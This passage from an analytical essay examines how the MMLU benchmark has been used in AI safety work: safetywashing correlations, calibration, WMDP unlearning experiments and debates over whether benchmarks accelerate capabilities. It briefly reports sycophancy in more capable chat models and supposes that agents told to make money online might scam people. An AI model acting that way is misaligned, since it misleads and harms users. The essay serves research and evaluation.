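| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 |
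| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

TruthfulQA ranked models much as an ordinary capability test would, with a correlation of 81.2%, although its name suggests that it measures honesty. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and describe the result as a gain in truthfulness. Scores on the tests of bias and jailbreak resistance did not follow capability in this way. Those tests therefore measure something other than capability, but as Ren and colleagues point out, that doesn't prove that they are good tests.

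The border between high and low correlations is uncertain because the sample has only 26 models. By a standard approximation, Discrim-Eval's 33% could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about −8% to 64%. The highest and lowest figures in the table are extreme enough that this uncertainty doesn't change how to read them. The WMDP figure is unsurprising, since WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse.

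MMLU had a more direct role in the part of the study on calibration. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of it using models' answers to MMLU. The Brier score, for which lower is better, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another measure, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds two quantities:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of p × (1 − p)

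Here p is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero. But the first model's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second's is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second model looks better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly.

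Ren and colleagues almost certainly didn't need MMLU. It was one of 12 tests that mostly ranked models similarly, so removing it would probably have changed the capabilities score very little. The calibration results were also about the same on two other question sets.

### Checking for side effects

Developers can try to make a model safer by removing knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, which is called unlearning. Damaging the whole model would also remove that knowledge, so researchers have to show that the model still works, and many use MMLU to do this.

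The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues released its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Hendrycks was one of the senior researchers. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most dangerous details. Unlearning aims to lower a model's WMDP score to the 25% expected from guessing without changing its MMLU score.

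The team also introduced an unlearning method called CUT, which trains a model on two kinds of text. On hazardous text, it pushes the model's internal activity away from the pattern produced by the prompt "You are an expert at" the topic and towards the pattern for "You are a novice at" it. On ordinary Wikipedia text, it penalises any change from the original model. The team compared CUT with three earlier methods, with these results in percent:

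| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| with LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| with SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| with SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| with CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| with CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Judged by WMDP alone, SSD seems to have had some success with computer security, but MMLU showed that Zephyr also lost 17 points of general knowledge. CUT removed far more of the hazardous knowledge and lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by only 1.5 points, though Yi's fell by almost four.

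After CUT, Zephyr kept most of its accuracy in college biology and college computer science, but its scores on virology and computer security fell sharply. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the method had removed introductory knowledge that a student might legitimately want. The overall average barely reflects this kind of damage. Virology makes up just over 1% of the test, so a 25-point drop in virology accuracy would lower the overall score by only 0.3 points. Virology also has many flawed questions, which makes it a poor measure of what a model has forgotten.

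Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, measured the damage more closely. They had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless questions each in biology and computer security, on topics close to the hazardous ones. They then tested Zephyr before and after unlearning with RMU, a later version of the WMDP team's method. Zephyr's MMLU score fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%, but its accuracy fell from 98% to 47% on the harmless biology questions and from 96% to 46% on the computer security ones. An expert had checked the computer security questions, but no human specialist had checked the biology questions.

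MMLU does detect broader damage. When Diamant and colleagues used RMU to remove biological knowledge from Llama 3 8B, its MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), most unlearning methods left a model's MMLU score within two points of the original, but one method lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 67.0% to 55.3%. A small drop on MMLU is therefore good evidence that a model has kept its general knowledge, but weak evidence that it has kept its knowledge of subjects close to the deleted one.

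Researchers still use MMLU in this way. *ICCU* (2026) describes MMLU's purpose as detecting collateral damage from unlearning. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which covers unlearning as well as defenses against jailbreaks and hidden triggers, supplements MMLU with tests of harmless skills close to the forbidden ones. That combination answers much of Diamant and colleagues' criticism. Saturation isn't a problem in these experiments because the models are small and score far below MMLU's ceiling.

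Other tests can do the same job, but MMLU's size gives it an advantage. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares two versions of an unlearning method on MMLU and several other tests. The reported results imply that the standard error of the difference was about half a point on MMLU and more than five points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. A two-point loss would be clear on MMLU but indistinguishable from noise on HumanEval. HellaSwag was nearly as precise as MMLU, but it covers only everyday situations.

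### Reports for governments

MMLU also reached officials through international assessments of AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024, in time for a summit of governments in Seoul. It includes a chart of AI performance since 1998 on benchmarks such as MMLU, GLUE, BIG-bench and GPQA. According to the report, general-purpose models did substantially worse than average human test subjects on many of these benchmarks in 2020 but had approached human level by 2024, though they may rely partly on memorised patterns. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, has a similar chart.

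The charts show the speed of progress fairly well, but they are less reliable for comparing models with people. They show human performance as a single line, although "human level" was a far higher standard on MMLU than on GLUE. A reader who thought the line represented the average person would greatly underestimate what a model had to know to reach it on MMLU.

Government decisions are hard to connect to these curves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* aims to inform policymakers but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report does describe decisions by companies. Several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They could not have answered that question with an MMLU score, which is an average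 over 57 school and professional subjects.

Governments now have tests closer to their concerns. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is based on the institute's own evaluations, which began in November 2023. They include sets of biology and chemistry questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. The institute also tests whether models can plan experiments and solve problems in the laboratory, because knowledge alone doesn't make a model as useful as an experienced researcher. The other benchmarks in the charts would have shown almost as well that models were improving quickly. MMLU's particular contribution was a continuous record of models' broad knowledge from GPT-3 onwards.

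### Moral and legal understanding

Anyone could have used MMLU's subject scores to follow models' progress on law and morality, and in 2024 Stanford's HELM project published results for all 57 subjects. But the forecasting contests and Ren and colleagues' capabilities score relied on the overall average. The WMDP team looked at individual subjects, but chose those closest to weapons and hacking. Hendrycks mentioned models' weakness in professional law to The Cognitive Revolution as an argument against memorisation, not as an assessment of their alignment.

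Ren and colleagues used ETHICS to measure moral knowledge instead of MMLU's two subjects on morality. ETHICS was the better choice because Moral Scenarios, one of the two subjects, has a confusing paired format.

A record of scores on the moral subjects might not have revealed much about safety anyway. In a study by Ren and colleagues, scores on ETHICS followed general capability as closely as those on almost any other test, so moral knowledge seems to improve as models become more capable. The researchers argue that safety work should concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve, and by that standard moral knowledge is a low priority. Behaviour doesn't necessarily improve with capability, though. The more capable chat models were better at recognising common moral judgements but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

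## Whether MMLU sped up AI capabilities

MMLU's most prominent users were companies trying to build more capable models. The test may therefore have sped up the progress that worried some of its makers. The case that this harmed safety has five steps:

1. MMLU gave developers a shared target.
2. They worked to raise their scores on it.
3. That work made their models more capable in general.
4. The same gains would have come later without MMLU.
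5. Faster progress left less time to make AI safe.

Developers clearly worked to raise their models' MMLU scores. People disagree about whether this work improved models in general, whether it would have happened without MMLU, and whether any resulting speedup did harm.

### Developers' efforts to raise the score

Besides advertising their MMLU scores, developers used them to choose training data. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that some labs "really try and optimize these numbers", perhaps by training on similar questions. He also said that deep learning researchers try many ideas, keep whatever performs best and often can't explain why it works. The choice of test therefore affects which ideas they keep.

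*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) made a stronger claim. The paper helps researchers judge whether their work reduces existential risk, the risk of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. It states that "nearly all progress in machine learning is driven by concrete goals and metrics" and that good benchmarks "spur large community research efforts". Hendrycks and Mazeika meant this as a reason to build benchmarks for safety problems, but by the same reasoning, MMLU could have sped up work on general knowledge.

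### Whether the work improved models in general

Training a larger model on more text usually raises its MMLU score and makes it better at almost everything else. Practice on exam questions helps much less with other tasks. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer models the same practice, the newer models lost most of their lead over older ones trained with the same amount of computing power.

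Choosing training data by benchmark score has had mixed results. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised scores on both MMLU and the science questions in ARC. But when Apple researchers selected data to match ten popular benchmarks, their model did worse on 39 other tests than a model trained on data chosen by DCLM's filter. Optimizing for benchmark scores can therefore reduce a model's general ability, and this kind of work may have slowed progress a little.

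Hendrycks said in September 2024 that models had become better at formatting answers and at particular tasks since GPT-4, but not broadly better. If he was right, the best models improved little in general ability during those 18 months, when MMLU featured in most major launches.

However, over the same period models came to need much less computing power to reach the same level, which also counts as progress in capabilities. Developers can use the computing power they save to train a better model. Hendrycks expected people to keep using MMLU for this kind of efficiency research after it stopped being a guide to the most advanced models. MMLU may well have affected efficiency more than it affected the best models' abilities.

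### From MMLU to MATH

MMLU also affected capabilities indirectly, because models' weak results on its STEM subjects led Hendrycks's group to create MATH. By 2024 Hendrycks thought MATH was perhaps the third most used benchmark, with MMLU in first place.

MATH gave developers training material as well as a target, because 7,500 of its 12,500 problems are for training. Hendrycks estimated that a company would have to spend several million dollars to collect a similar set, and he considered it legitimate to train on MATH's training problems. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, recalled that an early version of GPT-4 put its final answers in a box, as MATH requires. Hendrycks thought it did so because developers were training on those problems.

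He also said that models had improved at mathematics over the previous year because developers had created synthetic data for it. MATH was a natural test of whether this data worked. Mathematics problems have mattered more since developers began training reasoning models, because a program can check the answers automatically.

MATH therefore has a more direct connection to better models than MMLU does, but it is less clear how much of MATH's influence to attribute to MMLU. Researchers could easily see GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic without MMLU, and OpenAI built its own mathematics test, GSM8K. If MATH had not existed, someone else would probably soon have made a harder test than GSM8K.

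### The authors' own standard

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who were both authors of MMLU, set out a standard for judging work like it two years later. They warned that safety research can backfire by making AI systems more capable in general, a side effect they called a capabilities externality. A researcher might raise a model's score on a safety test by making the model safer without changing its general abilities, or by making it smarter overall. The second approach has an unclear effect on safety, since a smarter model can avoid more mistakes but also do more damage.

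Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that safety research should make systems safer than they would be by default, and that others were already doing plenty of work on capabilities. They did not think capabilities were bad in themselves.

Their paper includes a questionnaire with 15 questions, six of them about the balance between safety and capabilities. They filled it in for five papers, including two of their own, but not for MMLU. The likely answers for MMLU are below.

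| Question | Likely answer for MMLU |
|---|---|
| How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | It measures moral and legal knowledge, but these subjects are a small part of a general score |
| How could it speed up capabilities? | Developers can use it as a target and to choose training data |
| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on? | Yes, question answering |
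| Does it help research on general goals such as prediction, reasoning or efficiency? | Yes |
| In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? | Yes, since the questions come from school, university and professional exams |
| Does it advance safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities? | Yes, the team wanted models to learn law and morality during pretraining |

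MMLU would get a "yes" on all four yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" counts against a safety project. Hendrycks and Mazeika cautioned that no single answer is decisive, but four "yes" answers are a poor result. They answered "no" to all four for a well-known method of training neural networks to withstand deliberately altered inputs.

The questions have been applied to a benchmark, though one could object that they suit new training methods better because a benchmark doesn't change any model. One of the five completed questionnaires was for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. Its makers, who included Hendrycks and Mazeika, argued that it added little to capabilities research because it overlapped with an existing collection of games. They also disclosed that they had made a widely used software library more efficient for their experiments,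 which did contribute slightly to capabilities. The MMLU team couldn't have made the argument about overlap, because they built the test to measure knowledge that existing benchmarks left out.

A better defence is that researchers need capability tests to apply this standard. Hendrycks and Mazeika advised them to measure how a new safety method affects general capabilities, such as image recognition or scores in Atari games. Researchers can use MMLU to measure this for language models, as the "Safetywashing" study did. This is a real benefit, but other tests could have provided it too.

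By the 2022 standard, then, MMLU was mainly capabilities research with some uses in safety. This classification doesn't show how much difference MMLU made.

### Whether another test would have done the same

Without MMLU, developers would have had other benchmarks to aim for. HellaSwag and ARC came before it, BIG-bench was in use by 2022, and Microsoft's exam-based AGIEval appeared in April 2023. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup that a widely used benchmark is hard to abandon because people want to compare new models with older ones. MMLU therefore remained the standard for so long partly because it started early, and another test could have become entrenched in the same way.

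However, if HellaSwag had become the standard score, developers might have trained on more text about everyday life and less about academic subjects. In Apple's experiments, a model did far worse on MMLU when its training data had been selected to match HellaSwag rather than MMLU.

MMLU probably drew developers' attention to academic knowledge earlier than customers would have, but customers would eventually have done so anyway. Hendrycks joked that students wouldn't pay $20 a month to cheat with ChatGPT if it weren't any good. A company whose model did badly on university coursework would have heard about it from users, whatever the benchmarks showed.

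It is hard to guess how much later a similar test would have appeared without MMLU. AGIEval came two and a half years after MMLU, but its idea of using exams may have come from MMLU. Without MMLU, someone else might have thought of using exams sooner than that.

### Computing power and data

In the same interview, Hendrycks argued that computing power and data had driven most AI progress, and that people exaggerated the importance of new algorithms. He thought the main change to the design of language models in seven years was mixture of experts, in which a model uses only part of its network for each token. He guessed that this made models about 30% more efficient, a small gain compared with ten times as much computing power or text. His group had compared open models and found a correlation of roughly 95% between the computing power used in training and benchmark performance.

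If he was right, MMLU can't have made much difference, because more chips and more text would have improved models whatever developers chose to measure. For example, GPT-3 was the first model to score well above chance on MMLU, and OpenAI had trained it before the test existed.

But the correlation between computing power and performance is weaker evidence than it looks. If all developers used MMLU and similar tests to choose their data, all their models would have benefited without weakening the correlation, so it can't rule out such a benefit. Computing power may also depend partly on benchmarks, since a record score could help a company raise money for chips.

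Hendrycks was speaking just before reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 changed the picture. Training methods have mattered more since then than he expected.

His emphasis on computing power also seems to conflict with the 2022 claim that metrics drive nearly all progress. The two are compatible if metrics help researchers find out how to use computing power well. MMLU played a part in this by helping DeepMind's Chinchilla team persuade other developers to train smaller models on more text, though the idea didn't come from MMLU.

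### Whether faster progress left less time for safety

Many people who work on AI risk think AI progress is already too fast. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy explained her reasoning to some of them before her team offered grants for better measurements of what language models can do. She expected the work to make superhuman AI arrive sooner, which she thought was harmful because the world wasn't ready. But she believed the measurements would also help convince people of the danger and allow precautions to be tied to measured capabilities, and that these benefits would outweigh the harm.

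Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years, and described the responses in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (2023). (An RFP is a request for proposals.) Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive about the programme, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Even if everyone who didn't reply had been opposed, a slim majority of the 47 would still have been in favour.

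Some respondents had serious doubts. Nate Soares, who answered "no idea", thought such tests had a good chance of giving people a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what to do when a test revealed a danger. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but opposed spending millions of dollars on training new models for the purpose. Jonathan Uesato was positive, and even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, partly because those were less directly tied to general progress.

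These answers only partly apply to MMLU. Cotra proposed measuring what models could do in the real world, for a safety purpose stated in advance. MMLU measures general academic knowledge, so by Uesato's reasoning it is harder to justify than a test of something like hacking ability. Still, the survey suggests that most experienced people in the field did not think the risk of acceleration was enough to rule out measuring capabilities.

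Faster progress now may not reduce the total time available to prepare for AI risks. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a forum post, argues that more investment in language models now will significantly slow progress later. This could happen if early investment uses up the easiest improvements and leaves less room for a sudden jump. The author accepts that speeding up AI agents can reduce the time available to react to risks, and advises against deliberately speeding them up for the sake of safety. If the argument is right, safety researchers may have lost less than a month for each month of progress that MMLU brought forward.

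### Critics and defenders of capability benchmarks

People in AI safety who argue about speeding up AI capabilities mostly discuss capability benchmarks in general and rarely single out MMLU. Much of the debate has taken place on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

Charlie Steiner started one discussion by asking why some people regard capability benchmarks as safety work. He was mainly puzzled by benchmarks for programming and AI research. He could see how they help someone building an AI system, by showing where it needs to improve, but not how they help safety.

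One person replied that "capabilities are not bottlenecked on benchmarks", so another benchmark was very unlikely to change the pace of progress. This person thought that benchmarks helped governments and companies make better decisions, but that building them was probably not the most effective way to work on safety. Another person suggested that the leading companies had plenty of internal tests, so a public benchmark would inform everyone else without helping those companies much.

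Both replies are more convincing for a new benchmark today than for MMLU in 2020. Developers now have hundreds of tests, but few tests covered specialised knowledge when MMLU came out. The argument about internal tests also doesn't apply to small developers of open models, who depended on public benchmarks and on Hugging Face's free leaderboard.

Another participant pointed out that a benchmark designed to convince sceptics that AI is powerful may also convince them to invest in it. A later discussion, *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Guthmann, 2026), asked whether the benefits of benchmarking outweigh the harms ("EV" means expected value). Michael Dickens called faster AI development "the biggest con by far". He thought benchmarks could cause it by making progress more visible, which attracts investment, and by helping companies learn how to build more powerful systems. Nick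 Laing added that benchmarks give companies a clear target and a reason to compete for first place. He thought benchmarking had probably done more harm than good, but found this very hard to determine.

MMLU fits these descriptions well. Companies competed for the highest score, advertised their scores to customers and investors, and used the test to compare training data. But neither Dickens and Laing nor their critics, who thought the effect was small, estimated how much this sped up progress.

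### Hendrycks on benchmarks that should not be targets

In 2024, Labenz asked Hendrycks what responsibility benchmark makers have for their tests' effect on the field. Hendrycks replied that in some cases developers should not try to raise the score. His example was a planned test of practical virology, in which a model sees a photograph of a laboratory bench and must say what to do next to reach a given goal. A model that did well could help someone make a biological weapon, so he wanted scores to stay low. He also worried about a proposal to test AI agents by telling them to make money online, since the easiest way might be to scam people.

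Hendrycks said that the field had not thought much about the ethics of benchmarks because chatbots couldn't yet do much harm, and he expected this to change as AI agents improved. His examples were all of specific dangerous skills. If only such skills count, MMLU is mostly harmless, since even its virology questions test textbook knowledge. The standard he and Mazeika proposed in 2022 was much stricter because it also counted general improvements in capability as a possible harm.

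Hendrycks also thought capability tests could help slow AI down. He said that if the world ever wanted to limit how fast AI improved each year, it would need a way to measure the improvement. He was working on pattern-recognition puzzles for this purpose, and he wanted them to be too hard for people so that they would still be useful after models passed human level. MMLU can't be used this way because its best scores are already close to the ceiling.

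### What an estimate would need

The size of MMLU's effect depends on how much it raised the rate of progress and for how long:

time gained = r × T

Here r is the proportional increase in the rate of progress, compared with a world without MMLU, and T is the number of years the increase lasted. For about four years, MMLU was useful for comparing the best models. If it raised the rate by 1% throughout that time, it brought later models forward by 0.04 years, or about 15 days. If it raised the rate by 5%, it brought them forward by about 73 days. These percentages are illustrations, because r is unknown.

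Researchers could measure part of r with an experiment. They would train many small models on different datasets, choose the best dataset using a range of benchmarks that includes MMLU, and then choose again without MMLU. If the two choices differed, they would train a larger model on each dataset and compare the two models on tasks that none of the benchmarks covers. The FineWeb and DataComp-LM projects have published much of the data and software needed. To apply the result to leading models, researchers would also need companies' internal records of how often they chose data or methods because of an MMLU score.

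MMLU's effect on investment would be harder to isolate, because companies with high scores usually had better products too, and investors might have funded them anyway. Estimating it would require cases where the score changed but the product did not, such as Google's 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, which depended on an unusual way of running the test.

Without MMLU, another exam-based test might have appeared within a year, in which case T would be closer to one year than four. If MATH counts as part of MMLU's influence, r could be considerably larger.
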